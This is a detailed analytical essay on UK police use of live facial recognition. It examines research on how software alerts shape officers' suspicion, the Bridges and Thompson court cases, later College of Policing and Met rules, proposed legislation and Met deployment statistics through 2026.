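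In 1969, the sociologist David Matza described two ways of finding a suspect. In incidental suspicion, police start from a crime and look for someone with the means, motive and opportunity to have committed it. In bureaucratic suspicion, they start from their files and look at people with a record of similar behaviour, the "usual suspects". Fussey and colleagues say the bureaucratic kind is far more routine, although incidental suspicion is more common in detective stories.

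Davies and colleagues describe a Cardiff case from September 2017, when police were looking for a man who had committed eight burglaries in three days. A detective sent security camera images to the staff who search custody photographs and got a possible match the same day. Officers made an arrest the next day. The detective started from the burglaries, but the software could only suggest someone among about 450,000 custody photographs, so it could not have found a burglar the police had never arrested.

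In 1988, Gary Marx added the idea of categorical suspicion, which falls on people because of their age, sex, ethnicity or class. For example, a security guard might follow teenagers around a shop because they are teenagers. Norris and Armstrong studied the operators of ordinary surveillance cameras in the 1990s and found that the operators had considerable freedom to decide who was worth watching.

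### A suggestion in place of a hunch

Police officers have long valued the ability to recognise people. Fussey and colleagues mention neighbourhood officers who gain standing by knowing gang members on sight, and note that recognising someone can form part of the legal grounds for a stop and search. Davies and colleagues think this knowledge has become harder to keep because people move about more and officers change jobs fairly often. LFR replaces some of this knowledge. An officer at the first Stratford deployment could look for 489 people without having met any of them.

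With an alert, recognition starts with the software. Fussey and colleagues describe officers as "intermediaries" who interpret and act on the software's suggestion, which comes before any intuition of their own. They say the technology has a "framing and priming" role in suspicion. They do not define the two words separately, but framing seems to mean that the software determines which person officers consider and which photograph they compare that person with. Priming seems to mean that officers begin the comparison half expecting a match.

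They borrow the idea of an affordance from the psychologist James Gibson to explain how a machine can influence people without controlling them. An affordance is an action that an object makes possible or invites, as a handle invites pulling. An alert gives an officer a brief chance to pick someone out of a crowd and stop them, but the officer can still decline.

Early police studies showed that the law guides what officers do on the street without fully determining it, and Fussey and colleagues argue that the algorithm works in much the same way. But an officer can read a statute and a defendant can argue about its wording, while neither could find out why NEC's algorithm had paired two faces.

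The watchlist affects whom the system flags. It consists mostly of custody photographs, so nearly everyone on it is already known to the police. A person the police have never arrested will normally trigger an alert only if they resemble someone who has been arrested. Fussey and colleagues call this a digital reinvention of bureaucratic suspicion. Their examples include the Welsh list of suspected pickpockets at concerts and an attempt in Soho to add local "characters" known for antisocial behaviour.

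They also see a risk of categorical suspicion. If the police have arrested young people and members of some ethnic minorities disproportionately, as the Lammy Review of the justice system found in 2017, those groups will be over-represented in the photographs that staff use to build watchlists. Facial recognition software has also been less accurate in tests for older people, women and some people of colour, who may therefore face more false alerts.

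The trials provide little evidence about this part of the argument. Davies and colleagues counted 107 women and 17 people from minority ethnic backgrounds among those matched in Wales, excluding the Champions League. They saw no overt racial discrimination, but warned that this might only reflect who was on the watchlists. Without knowing the make-up of the watchlists and the crowds, we cannot tell from these counts whether the software or the operators treated any group differently.

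### Where the discretion moved

Discretion remained after the computer took over the task of initially recognising faces, but much of it moved to people who made their choices before the cameras were turned on.

While planning one London deployment, some officers wanted a watchlist of everybody wanted in the city, which staff said would have meant more than 23,700 people. The lists used at the deployments never had more than 2,401 names, but the Met's written criteria for adding people were loose. One allowed names "to support ongoing policing activity with regards to a specific problem or location", which could cover almost anybody an officer found troublesome.

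The police also had to choose where and when to use the cameras. The Met justified Stratford with crime figures showing that the borough had London's fourth-highest rate of violence and fifth-highest rate of robbery. The cameras stood almost half a mile from its worst crime spot, partly because they were easier to install there. The Met justified Leicester Square by pointing to crime connected with the West End's nightlife, but ran the operation during the day because the cameras worked poorly in low light. The daytime crowd would have been rather different.

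Technical settings also affected who could come under suspicion. On the first day of the Champions League operation, the software examined a face only if there were at least 80 pixels between the eyes. The next day staff cut this to 40, which allowed the cameras to take in more of the scene. Changing the zoom also made some faces readable to the software and others unreadable. Officers were alerted only to resemblances that met the matching threshold.

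After an alert, police still had to decide whether the match was correct and whether to stop the person. Fussey and colleagues describe these decisions as negotiations between an operator and the computer, between operators looking at the same screen, and between officers in the van and those on the street. They think the Court of Appeal overlooked these later choices in August 2020, when it criticised how much freedom the police had to choose who went on the watchlist and where the cameras were used.

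An officer on ordinary patrol who stops a suspicious person has usually noticed them, formed the suspicion and decided to act on it, and can be asked to explain each step. With LFR, staff may have chosen the name two weeks earlier, a planner the site and a technical team the threshold, while one officer judged the match and another made the stop, so nobody made the whole decision. Dividing the decision this way seems a larger change than the alert's effect on the officer's mind, which the article emphasises most, and it can be seen without guessing what officers were thinking.

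### Why "assisted" and not "automated"

The word "assisted" comes from the Cardiff report of September 2018, two years before the joint article appeared online. Davies and colleagues objected that "automated" suggests an algorithm deciding by itself whether two faces match. An algorithm does roughly that at an airport passport gate, where a traveller stands still and looks straight at the camera, but it did not do so in Cardiff.

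That November, the Cardiff team brought the term "assisted" to a wider audience in Cardiff University's *Evaluating the Use of Automated Facial Recognition Technology in Major Policing Operations* (2018) and in a general article, *How facial recognition technology aids police* (Davies, Dawson and Innes, 2018). The article contrasted what the police were really doing with films such as *Minority Report*, and the evaluation had described part of its purpose as "myth-busting". At this stage, then, the team used "assisted" mainly to correct exaggerated ideas about the technology.

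The joint article uses the same word to make a more critical argument. If the system only assists, officers have room to exercise judgement, and researchers should look at how they use it. This is a good reason to prefer the term, but the term fits awkwardly with the claim that officers are intermediaries for a suggestion that begins in the software. An assistant normally helps with something another person has started, but in the article's account the officer finishes what the computer started.

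The system discards nearly all faces without anyone looking at them, so "automated" is also still accurate for most of what it does. "Assisted" describes only what happens after an alert.

### How well the older ideas fit

Bureaucratic suspicion describes some watchlists well and others poorly. Police put suspected pickpockets on the watchlist for the Kasabian concert because of what they thought these people had done at earlier events, before anyone had stolen a phone that evening. They were usual suspects in exactly Matza's sense, and so were the Soho "characters" whom officers tried to add.

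Someone wanted on a warrant for a particular assault is in a different position, because the suspicion began with an incident, an investigation and usually a court's decision. The watchlist is only a way of finding the person. At Soho and Romford the photographs came from police files, but the Met's stated criterion for including people was that they were wanted for violent offences. As far as staff kept to that criterion, LFR helped the police pursue ordinary suspicion based on an incident.

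Neither of Matza's categories covers the 14 people in London whom officers stopped by mistake because their faces resembled somebody else's. They had not behaved suspiciously, and the police were not interested in their records. Mistaken identity is much older than LFR, and an officer carrying a printed photograph can also stop the wrong person. But no officer on foot could compare every passer-by with 2,000 photographs, so resemblance alone can hardly have been such a regular reason for stopping strangers before. If alerts produced a new kind of suspicion, suspicion based on resemblance alone is the best candidate.

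### Deference to the machine, or a cheap check

Fussey and colleagues describe the London officers' tendency to "agree with (cede discretion to) the algorithm", which treats agreeing and ceding discretion as the same thing. But an officer can agree with a suggestion after thinking about it, or act on one without believing it. The officers accepted 26 of 42 alerts, which shows how often they acted but not why.

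The officers may simply have seen a stop as a quick way to check whether a match was right. If an officer thinks that letting a wanted person go is twice as bad as stopping the wrong person, it is worth stopping anyone with more than a one-in-three chance of being the right one. In London, 36% of completed stops found the right person. An officer with those priorities, and a perfectly accurate idea of how often alerts were wrong, could therefore have made a similar set of stops without deferring to the computer. The 36% is an average, so some matches must have been weaker, but an officer looking for people wanted for violence might well have accepted worse odds.

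Much of the evidence fits this explanation as well as it fits deference. Officers who disagreed about a match intervened, which is sensible if checking takes little effort. Officers sometimes relied on a high score to decide, and the highest scores did turn out to be reliable. They had only seconds to decide, and asking for a name would resolve doubts that another look at the pictures might not.

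Some of what researchers saw fits deference better. Anyone who knew the real odds of an alert being correct would have known that most of these stops fell short of the balance of probability. At Stratford, after the overconfident briefings, officers probably trusted the alerts more than was justified.

The control room rejected none of the first seven alerts but 16 of the next 35, which suggests that officers there learned from experience. Fussey and colleagues say that the rate of rejection "increased slightly" after the first rejection, at Soho, but that understates the change.

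Computer Weekly describes the "presumption to intervene" as a form of automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's output over other evidence. That may be right for the first deployments. For the later ones, the trials do not show whether officers trusted the software or merely thought a stop was a minor inconvenience. Better training about errors might correct misplaced trust, but it would do little to restrain an officer who already knows how likely an alert is to be wrong and thinks the chance of a correct match justifies taking a few minutes of a stranger's time.

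Officers may have acted on weak matches because a check took little effort, but that does not support the police claim that a human decision protects the public. Officers who accept poor odds will stop many innocent people even when they judge each match carefully. Part of the joint article's argument also still holds, since officers had no weak resemblance to act on until the software supplied one.

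It is also hard to think of an observation that would have disproved Fussey and colleagues' theory. They count time pressure, boredom and the position of the street team among the ways the technology shapes suspicion. They describe a Welsh operator who trusted the technology less after a run of false alerts, and conclude that it had reduced his suspicion. This breadth makes the theory a realistic description of what happened in the vans, but it means that both accepting and rejecting alerts count in its favour.

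### What the Welsh rejections change

Across the 12 Welsh events, operators accepted 158 of 2,900 alerts, about 5%. Bad photographs, a low threshold and missing log entries partly explain this low share, so the later events are a fairer test. With the newer algorithm, operators accepted 55 of 170 alerts (32%), about half the share in London.

These figures are hard to reconcile with any general claim that LFR makes officers defer. The two forces used software from the same company for much the same job, yet Welsh operators rejected most of its alerts. Where officers did defer, it must have depended heavily on local conditions such as the briefing and the number of alerts. Fussey and colleagues would probably accept this, as they stress that the two forces used the system differently and that some officers were sceptical.

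The rejections are weaker evidence against the claim about framing. During the Champions League week, operators studied more than 2,600 pairs of faces, and the software had chosen the person each time. They dismissed nearly all of those people, but they would not otherwise have looked at them. Still, the system is meant to direct attention, so showing that it did proves little. The more interesting claim is that an alert makes an officer more willing to think a stranger is a wanted criminal, and the Welsh operators mostly did not think that about the people the software chose.

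This evidence also doesn't cover most of the use of live facial recognition in Wales. Computer Weekly counts 69 operational trials by South Wales Police between 2017 and 2020, but the Cardiff fieldwork ended in March 2018.

### What a comparison with ordinary stops would show

Fussey and colleagues note that police usually look for wanted people with directed and sometimes covert methods, which might mean watching an address or waiting outside a workplace. Officers doing this already know whom they are looking for and go where that person is likely to be, whereas officers using LFR wait where there are crowds.

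In London, LFR led to nearly two wrong stops for each right one. That rate could be compared with the rate for officers searching the same streets with a folder of photographs. If the rates were the same, an alert would be a faster version of an old practice, but if officers using photographs made far fewer mistakes, the alert itself would be the likely cause of the extra stops. Neither research team collected figures for officers using photographs.

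This is a guess that I can't reliably put numbers on, but officers on foot would probably stop fewer people and be right more often, because they could remember only a few faces and would have other clues, such as where the person was and who was with them. They would also miss almost everyone on a list of 2,000, so a comparison would have to count the wanted people found as well as the mistakes.

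Researchers could isolate priming by showing two groups of officers the same pairs of photographs and telling one group that the computer had issued an alert and the other that a colleague had picked out the pair. Randomly adding a high or low score would show how much the score influenced the officers, regardless of how alike the faces looked.

South Wales Police could have used its blue watchlist, which was made up of its own staff, to test operators' judgements in the field. At the Champions League, operators rejected 196 of the 367 blue alerts and accepted at most 14. The force could have asked each staff member whether they had been in front of that camera at that time, and so found out when operators had accepted a wrong match or rejected a correct one. But the colour showed operators that the alert concerned a colleague, so a proper test would have had to hide that.

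### The argument since the joint article

Fussey, Murray and the criminologist Amy Stevens made this argument to a House of Lords committee in September 2021. As Computer Weekly reports, they said that surveillance in Britain usually begins once there is some suspicion of a person, whereas LFR treats everybody who passes as suspicious and then rules them out. They warned that relying too much on a tool could turn a human decision into an automated one in practice. They wanted the police to record how often, and in what circumstances, users decided against its advice. These records would help to show whether officers were deferring to the system or checking alerts because it took little effort, particularly if officers also noted how sure they were.

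Fussey (2025), in *Facial recognition*, a handbook chapter, expands the claim into five changes to suspicion:

- Surveillance comes before suspicion, when it should follow it.
- Suspicion begins in a system whose reasoning nobody can question, while a human hunch can at least be challenged.
- The technology gives a new structure to bureaucratic suspicion and can reinforce assumptions of guilt.
- The cameras are visible but the list is secret, which blurs the legal line between open and covert surveillance.
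- Unequal accuracy adds to categorical suspicion and makes it look scientific.

The points about secrecy and unexplained reasoning are persuasive and do not depend on how officers behaved in the vans. The other points need more care. Fussey writes that all faces are "deemed suspicious in the first instance", but a comparison that produces no alert gives officers no reason to suspect anyone. A sufficient objection is that the police process the faces of people they do not suspect. Fussey's phrase about assumptions of guilt also goes further than the joint article he cites for it, which records how officers reacted to alerts but not whether they thought the people they stopped were guilty.

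He is also much more critical of human oversight than the joint article was. He writes that people rarely have the ability or motivation to examine complex AI processes objectively, and that a "human-in-the-loop", a person who must approve what the system proposes, can become a façade for missing regulation. The word "assisted" appears only in the chapter's reading list. But officers in the vans had to compare two faces, not examine an AI process. They did it badly, but they prevented 16 attempted stops in London, so their check was a poor safeguard rather than a façade.

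Scholars disagree about what an alert justifies. Fussey writes in his chapter that in the UK a computer match counts as reasonable suspicion for a stop and search. Karen Yeung and Wenlong Li argued in a September 2025 paper that an alert is not enough by itself, because it may be wrong, and that an alert alone does not oblige the matched person to answer questions. Fussey may be describing police practice while Yeung and Li describe the law. If both are right, officers have been relying on a kind of suspicion that the law does not recognise.

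Yeung and Li also criticise how the police ran the trials. In the University of Birmingham's *Police facial recognition trials resemble a ‘Wild West’*, Yeung says that earlier trials failed to consider socio-technical impacts, the effects of people and technology working together. This criticism is fair to the Met, whose own evaluation focused on technical performance, but less fair to the Cardiff team, who organised their whole evaluation around how the software, operators and force affected one another.

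The fullest later treatment is Fussey and Murray's book *Facial Recognition Surveillance* (2025), which draws on observation of police deployments. Its publisher describes facial recognition as both shaping and shaped by the places where the police use it, which is close to the joint article's view. In an endorsement the publisher prints, Başak Çali, an Oxford professor of international law, reads the book as showing that algorithmic decisions undermine police discretion. The joint article had said that LFR expands discretion in some ways and constrains it in others. On Çali's reading, the argument has become more pessimistic, though an endorsement is weak evidence of what a book argues.

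Gikay (2026), responding to a Home Office consultation, lists Fussey and Murray's 2025 work among the proposals for a moratorium on facial recognition in public places. The joint article had deliberately avoided the question of a moratorium.

Computer Weekly refers to a "growing body of research" on how LFR changes suspicion. Fussey co-wrote three of the four academic works it relies on most, and all three draw on what he saw in London between June 2018 and February 2019. Yeung and Li are independent of him, but their criticisms concern the law and the design of the trials more than how officers think. The later writing has made the argument clearer and broader but has added few new observations of officers judging alerts.

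It has also paid less attention to suspicion that arises without an alert. At Romford in February 2019, a Computer Weekly reporter saw police stop two people who had covered their faces near the van to avoid being processed by the system. The officers formed their own suspicion by watching how people behaved, much as officers in the early police studies did, but this behaviour was a response to the cameras.

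## How written procedure changed after the trials

Officers in both trials worked mostly from briefings. The judges in *R (Bridges) -v- CC South Wales & ors*, a legal challenge to the Welsh trial, noted that South Wales Police published its operating procedures for LFR in November 2018. This was eight months after the Cardiff researchers finished watching officers use it. In London, Fussey and Murray had to work out the intended order of events largely from what officers were told at the start of a shift.

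There is now far more written procedure than there was during the trials. The Metropolitan Police lists a policy, a legal mandate, data protection and equality assessments, and a 2025 annual report for LFR on its website. But courts and campaigners have concentrated on the decisions police make before they turn the cameras on. The rules for responding to an alert have changed too, mainly by moving the decision from the control room to officers on the street.

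### Where the pressure came from

The London Policing Ethics Panel, an independent body that advises the Mayor, published its final report on LFR in May 2019, three months after the last Romford deployment. It set five conditions for further use. The benefits to public safety had to outweigh any loss of trust, and the Met needed evidence that the technology would not bring gender or racial bias into its operations. Senior officers had to authorise each deployment as necessary and proportionate, and the Met and the Mayor's office had to draw up strict guidelines. The only condition that dealt directly with the person judging an alert required operators to be trained in the risks and to understand that they were accountable.

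The Met announced in January 2020 that it would move from trials to operational use. Paul Wiles, the government's Biometrics Commissioner, warned that the plan might go beyond what the law allowed (Thompson, 2020, *MPS warned operational use of LFR could fall outside legal framework*). The High Court had ruled the previous September that South Wales Police's use of the technology was lawful, but Ed Bridges, the Cardiff man who had brought the case with the campaign group Liberty, appealed.

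In August 2020 the Court of Appeal decided largely in his favour. It found that the rules left individual officers too much discretion over whom they could put on a watchlist and where they could use the cameras. It also found fault with the force's data protection assessment, and found that the force had not properly checked whether the software was biased by race or sex.

Neither area of discretion concerns what an officer does with an alert, though the judges touched on that step when they considered bias. South Wales Police had pointed out that an officer always checked a match before anyone acted on it. The court thought this did not satisfy the force's legal duty to consider equality, and observed that people make mistakes too, particularly over identification. But it did not require any particular way of checking a match, so a force could comply with the ruling by tightening its rules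 on watchlists and locations without changing how officers judged alerts.

South Wales Police also described the ruling in narrow terms. When the force announced new trials in Cardiff, it said the ruling had raised a "small number of policy areas" to resolve (Jacques, 2022, *South Wales Police to resume trial deployments of live facial recognition technology*). The trials were meant to test the system for bias. The force returned to using LFR after a report found no risk of bias, according to ITV News' *South Wales Police to bring back facial recognition cameras* (2023).

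After the ruling, the Surveillance Camera Commissioner, who then oversaw police use of public cameras, issued advice to forces in England and Wales. The College of Policing, the professional body for police in England and Wales, then wrote more detailed guidance. *Police use of live facial recognition technology* (College of Policing, 2021) announced a public consultation on the draft, which ran from 17 May to 27 June 2021. The final version, *Live facial recognition* (College of Policing, 2022), came out on 22 March 2022, six days after the report that South Wales Police was resuming its trials.

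The College's text is "authorised professional practice", which officers are expected to follow unless they have a good reason not to. Chief officers must also write their own procedures, which can be more binding. For example, all police officers and staff in Surrey and Sussex must follow Sussex Police's *Live facial recognition standard operating procedure*.

In October 2022 the Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy, at the University of Cambridge, published an audit of three police uses of facial recognition, one by the Met and two by South Wales Police. The Centre found that all three fell short of minimum legal and ethical standards, and called for a ban on police use in public spaces. The College had issued its guidance seven months earlier, so the audit can't have prompted it. The Met did not replace its policy until almost two years after the audit, following a new dispute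 about a stop.

### The dispute that produced the Met's current policy

On 23 February 2024, officers near London Bridge stopped Shaun Thompson, a community worker, after the software matched him to his brother. Twenty days later, the Met decided to review its LFR policy. In their High Court judgment, *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis*, Holgate and Farbey (2026) give both dates but do not say that one event led to the other.

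Thompson and Silkie Carlo of Big Brother Watch sued in May 2024. They argued that the policy placed too few limits on who could go on a watchlist and where the police could use LFR, the same two issues as in the Bridges case. In June the Met asked to pause the case while it finished its review. It accepted that parts of the policy were unclear and might make the force seem more permissive than it meant to be. The Met published the current policy on 11 September 2024.

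Thompson's original claim concerned the policy in force when officers stopped him. It was settled that December, and the settlement included a payment to him. The case continued as a challenge to the new policy, and the court dismissed that challenge on 21 April 2026. Local Government Lawyer's *Met Police to roll out permanent static facial recognition cameras* reports that the claimants plan to appeal.

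The judgment contains little about alerts. Holgate and Farbey stressed that they were not ruling on the merits of LFR. They had to decide only whether the policy left officers so much freedom over deployments that their decisions could be arbitrary, and the claimants did not argue that using LFR under the policy was disproportionate. The court therefore found the policy lawful without considering how well it guards against hasty or mistaken stops. Because Thompson settled, the case also produced no ruling on whether officers had treated him lawfully.

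### How far the research shaped the rules

The College's guidance refers to outside academic studies, according to Biometric Update's *New guidance on live facial recognition use by British police sparks debate*. It also calls the checking of an alert "adjudication", as Fussey and Murray did, but this is weak evidence of influence because police and researchers may already have shared the term. Neither fact connects a particular rule to a particular finding.

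The link to the courts is better documented. Professional Security presented the College's guidance as following the Bridges ruling, which the guidance cites. British Transport Police's *LFR policy* (2026), written for a pilot, comes with a legal mandate that covers changes made after Bridges. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition rollout widens as police oversight rules take shape* reports a later change, in which Essex Police paused its use of LFR in March 2026 over concerns about accuracy and bias, revised its procedures, and said it was confident that it could resume.

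### The decision moves to the street

In the Met's trial plan, an officer in the control room judged the match and the intervention team acted on that decision. The College of Policing has since reversed these roles. Its *Terminology*, as it stood on 28 January 2026, defines adjudication as "a human assessment of an alert" by an "LFR engagement officer", with the LFR operator's support "as needed", to decide "whether to engage further" with the person. The engagement officer is roughly equivalent to a member of the trials' intervention team, and the operator is the person at the screen.

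The Met gives the public a similar account in a leaflet it disclosed in October 2023, which says that after an alert "a police officer at the scene" will decide whether to speak to the person. The Home Office, which uses LFR to enforce immigration law, has adopted the College's definition in its *IE Facial Recognition Policy* and says its terms are in line with those of police forces.

At Romford, a street officer who stopped someone against the advice of the operators in the van was departing from the plan. Under the College of Policing's national definition, the street officer decides, and the operator's view only supports that decision. The Romford stops made without the operators' agreement could now fall within this definition, provided the officer had assessed the alert first.

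There is a good argument for moving the decision to officers on the street, who can see a person's height, build and walk, and can look again at close range. With the watchlist picture in hand, an officer in Soho might have noticed that the man he was about to question lacked the moles in the photograph. The change also means that staff in the van don't have to describe someone by radio before the person disappears.

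But it weakens the protection that two separate judgements gave. In the invented example used earlier, the police would stop 40% of wrongly matched people if only the street officer's view counted, 16% if both officers had to agree, and 64% if either could act alone, as happened at Romford. A single decision-maker is therefore better than the practice at Romford but worse than the two-stage check the Met had planned. The College's phrase "as needed" allows a real second opinion but does not require one.

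The new equipment may make that second opinion harder to get. According to Computer Weekly, the Met plans to put fixed LFR cameras on lampposts and other street furniture across the West End and Soho by the end of 2026. Officers will monitor them remotely, although the cameras will run only when officers are in the area. Remote monitoring will prevent anyone from jumping out of the van to make a stop, as an officer did in Soho in 2018, but it will also prevent an operator from leaning out to point at the person in the crowd.

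### The trial weaknesses beside the later rules

The table pairs each weakness seen in the trials with the later rule that comes closest to addressing it. Some rules are national and others apply to a single force.

| Point | In the trials | Later rule or practice | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who judges an alert | An officer in the control room | An engagement officer, with the operator's support "as needed" (College of Policing) | Guidance from March 2022; wording as of January 2026 |
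| Who decides on a stop | The control room in theory, but street officers often acted alone at Romford | The engagement officer (College); "a police officer at the scene" (Met leaflet) | January 2026; October 2023 |
| What street officers see | Alerts reached the van and the street together, with lower-scoring candidates | The College's definition of adjudication has no rule on what a device may show | January 2026 |
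| Threshold | 0.55 in London, 0.55 to 0.60 in Wales | South Wales Police: no more than one false alert in 1,000 | November 2018 |
| Where officers stand | Sometimes directly beneath the cameras | Officers must consider "environmental factors", but the definition sets no distance (College) | January 2026 |
| Age of the watchlist | Nearly two weeks at Soho | Less than 24 hours, with deletion straight after the deployment (Met policy) | As reported in June 2026 |
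| Records | Patchy logbooks in Wales | Annual report (Met); auditors asked for consistent records of how long data is kept (South Wales Police) | 2025; undated |
| People stopped by mistake | The London script left out the watchlist | The leaflet explains the watchlist (Met) | October 2023 |
| Training | About three hours with an engineer in Wales | Trained personnel must review alerts (College) | From March 2022 |

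The rule on the age of the watchlist is the clearest improvement. The Met dropped a looser promise on this during the trials, but its policy now includes a limit. A new list can still contain outdated information. Even if staff had copied the Met's own records the night before, the list would have included the man at Soho whose case the courts had already dealt with.

The Welsh limit on false alerts is much less strict in practice than it looks. The limit is one in 1,000, and if that means one in 1,000 faces, it allows 30 false alerts in a crowd of 30,000. The Met's own figure for the London deployments would just meet the limit, although most of the people its officers stopped had been misidentified. A better rule would set a minimum share of alerts that must be correct, and a force could enforce it only by checking the alerts its officers reject.

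The same Welsh procedures ordinarily kept under-18s off watchlists because the software was less accurate for young faces. That rule would have prevented the stop of the 15-year-old at Romford, who was on the Met's list. It would probably not have helped the 14-year-old, whom the software wrongly matched to somebody else.

The 2018 procedures are also old. After a data protection audit of South Wales and Gwent Police, auditors asked the Welsh force to review its LFR policies at suitable intervals, show which version of a document was current and tell staff about changes, Nation.Cymru reported. An operator who has not heard about a new rule will keep applying the old one when judging alerts. The Met's website announced that updated LFR documents would appear by March 2026, but the same notice was still there in mid-November, so the September 2024 policy remained in force.

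The Metropolitan Police has published a separate policy for one unofficial use of the Romford devices, photographing someone and searching the watchlist for them without an alert. It calls this operator-initiated facial recognition and is running a six-month test with a small number of trained users, who may use it to identify someone or to judge whether a detained person poses a risk. A separate policy is sensible because the officer forms a suspicion before searching.

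The Met's leaflet gives people more information than the trial script did. It explains that the police are looking for people "wanted by the police or the courts" and that their faces go on a "watchlist" made for each operation. Someone the software has wrongly matched can at least use it to work out why an officer has approached them. It does not explain what an officer may do if an innocent person has no documents and refuses to give fingerprints, which was a harder question raised by the trials. Five years after Romford, officers threatened Thompson with arrest when he declined to give his fingerprints.

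The training rule closes an obvious gap, because Welsh operators had learned on the job once the football was over. But the College's requirement that reviewers be trained could be met by teaching them either to use the software or to compare unfamiliar faces, which are different skills. The ethics panel had been more specific in asking that operators understand the risks.

### Moving early, and cases of doubt

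The College of Policing's guidance puts the steps in the same order as the Met's trial plan. According to its summary, *Live facial recognition technology guidance published*, an officer reviews the alert "before a decision is made to engage with the individual". An officer who stops someone before anyone has finished judging the match is therefore not following the guidance.

The College's definition of adjudication does not forbid officers from walking towards a person while they assess an alert, or tell them to hold back until they decide. The officer who judges the alert is now already on the street and can compare the two pictures while keeping the person in sight. A ban on approaching would be odd, since the four people whom officers lost in the London trials all disappeared before anyone could stop them. The College's wording would allow the clearer radio instructions that Fussey and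 Murray proposed, but a force would have to write them into its own procedure.

The new arrangement makes it harder to tell when an officer has moved too soon. At Romford, the researchers could see that street officers had set off while people in the van were still arguing. If one officer on the street judges the alert alone, an observer sees only that the officer looked at a device and then stopped somebody. A hurried glance and a careful comparison will look much the same, and would be identical in a record that gives only the outcome.

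The national guidance is neutral on doubtful matches. The College of Policing defines an engagement officer as someone who adjudicates an alert, "which may or may not result in that officer undertaking an engagement". This rules out an automatic stop after every alert but doesn't specify how sure an officer has to be. Officers must take account of subject, system and environmental factors, such as a person's age or glasses, the camera angle and the light. Considering these should remind officers of the ways a match can be wrong, but officers who are still unsure get no instruction on whether to engage.

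In this respect the College's definition is looser than the instruction London officers received during the trials, which required a match to be credible on the balance of probability. Officers often ignored that standard, but Fussey and Murray could at least measure their decisions against it. Under the College's definition alone, an officer who thinks a match has a one-in-three chance of being right can decide to "engage further" and ask for a name.

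This may be deliberate. The police do not need reasonable suspicion to speak to someone, and a short conversation is often the quickest way to settle a doubt. That argument depends on the conversation being voluntary, so it is much weaker if the officer is prepared to arrest a person who won't cooperate. Officers already doubted that Thompson was the man on the watchlist when they questioned him, as Holgate and Farbey record, but they still expected him to prove he wasn't.

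A force could settle the matter with a written rule that officers should not stop anyone unless they think the match is more likely right than wrong. It would also have to say whose view prevails when the operator and the engagement officer disagree. A rule against stopping in cases of doubt might have prevented the two correct arrests that street officers made at Romford without the agreement of staff in the van. But it would at least leave the decision to senior officers, who could defend it in public, rather than to whoever is nearest when the alert arrives.

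### What the government plans to put into law

No Act of Parliament specifically authorises the police to use LFR. Garbett (2026), a member of the London Assembly, notes in *The unchecked expansion of live facial recognition technology in London* that the Met acknowledges this. The police rely on their general powers together with human rights, equality and data protection law. In the 2026 case, the claimants accepted that the Met had the legal power to use the technology.

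The government began to consider a dedicated law in 2025, when the Home Office opened its *Consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2025) on 4 December. The consultation closed on 12 February 2026. In May the government announced in the King's Speech, which lists its planned laws, that a Police Reform Bill would include the new framework. The Home Office had promised to respond to the consultation within 12 weeks but responded on 4 November, about six months late. The consultation received 13,845 submissions, according to Biometric Update's *UK plan to use LFR for immigration control tests limit of proportionality*, and many respondents wanted facial recognition to be exceptional rather than routine.

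In the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (2026), ministers promise specific powers and obligations for the police, and one independent body to take over from the existing regulators. The accompanying announcement, the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), gives more detail:

- The police could use facial recognition only when officers believed that wanted people could be in the area.
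- Independent testers would have to check the technology for bias by age, gender and race.
- The new watchdog could seek a court injunction to stop a force from using it.
- The government would write a legal code of practice for all forces, in consultation with the watchdog.

None of these measures covers how an officer should judge an alert or when to stop someone. The announcement mentions a human decision only in a quotation from Neil Basu, a former head of counter-terrorism policing, who assumes that "a real police officer" will make the final choice. The rule about where wanted people could be addresses the question of location in the Bridges case, and the bias tests address the court's complaint about equality, so the law would again be strongest on what happens before an alert.

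Critics have called for similar changes. Twelve groups, including Liberty and Big Brother Watch, set out their minimum demands in a joint statement. According to Computer Weekly's *Civil society*, they want a judge or an independent authority to approve each deployment, and police to show that the person they are looking for will be there. These demands would reduce the number of alerts but would not change what happens to someone the software wrongly matches at an approved deployment.

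The code of practice is the most likely place for a rule on alerts. It could set out who decides, how sure they must be, and what officers must record when they reject a match. Big Brother Watch objects that codes offer little legal accountability if the police break them. But a code has an advantage for rules on alerts, because the government could revise it more easily than an Act as equipment changes. Its value would depend on whether the new watchdog checked how officers behaved in the street or only read their forces' policies.

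William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, welcomed the plans on 17 November but asked for more detail. Biometric Update's *UK biometrics commissioner warns facial recognition oversight plans lack detail* lists his questions, including what the Act will contain, what the government will leave to the code, and whether the new body will have enough money and expertise. He wanted answers before ministers put the Bill to Parliament, which they had not yet done.

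## How officers have responded to alerts since 2020

In the first eight months of 2026, the Metropolitan Police used live facial recognition on the public 240 times, or about seven times a week. The Essex researchers had watched six deployments in eight months. The force now publishes the number of alerts and arrests for every deployment, but it is much harder to find out what officers did between an alert and any arrest.

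### What the Met counts

The table covers three overlapping periods. The figures for the first come from the force's latest annual report, as summarised by Jacques (2025) in *LFR helping to make the capital safer, according to new report*. The numbers of faces and arrests for calendar 2025, the newest full year, come from the local news site SE Londoner. The 2026 row totals the January to August entries in the Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026).

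| Period | Deployments | Faces scanned | Alerts | False alerts | Arrests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 to September 2025 | 203 | Over 3 million | 2,077 | 10 | 962 |
| Calendar 2025 | – | 3.5 million | About 2,140 | 12 | 1,010 |
| January to August 2026 | 240 | About 4 million | 2,372 | 13 | 1,230 |

The number of alerts for 2025 is calculated from two figures. Sir Mark Rowley, the Met's commissioner, gave 12 false alerts for the year in the Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of live facial recognition*, and SE Londoner put false alerts at 0.56% of the total. The number of faces is less certain, because the police figures in Biometric Update's *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (4.2 million faces and more than 1,100 arrests) are for "last year", which may mean a different twelve months.

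False alerts have fallen sharply. They made up 87.5% of the Met's alerts in 2020, according to SE Londoner. Between January and 10 September 2024, the system produced one false alert for every 33,435 faces, and in 2026 it has produced one for roughly every 300,000. The court papers in the Thompson case suggest that a higher alert threshold is one reason for the more recent improvement. Holgate and Farbey record that the threshold was 0.60 until June 2024, 0.62 for about two weeks in July and 0.64 from 25 July.

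In the trials at Soho and Romford, only three of the 37 scored alerts reached 0.64, and all three were correct. By raising the alert threshold, the Met has therefore removed most of the doubtful matches that its officers used to judge badly. This means the fall in errors does not show that officers now judge faces any better.

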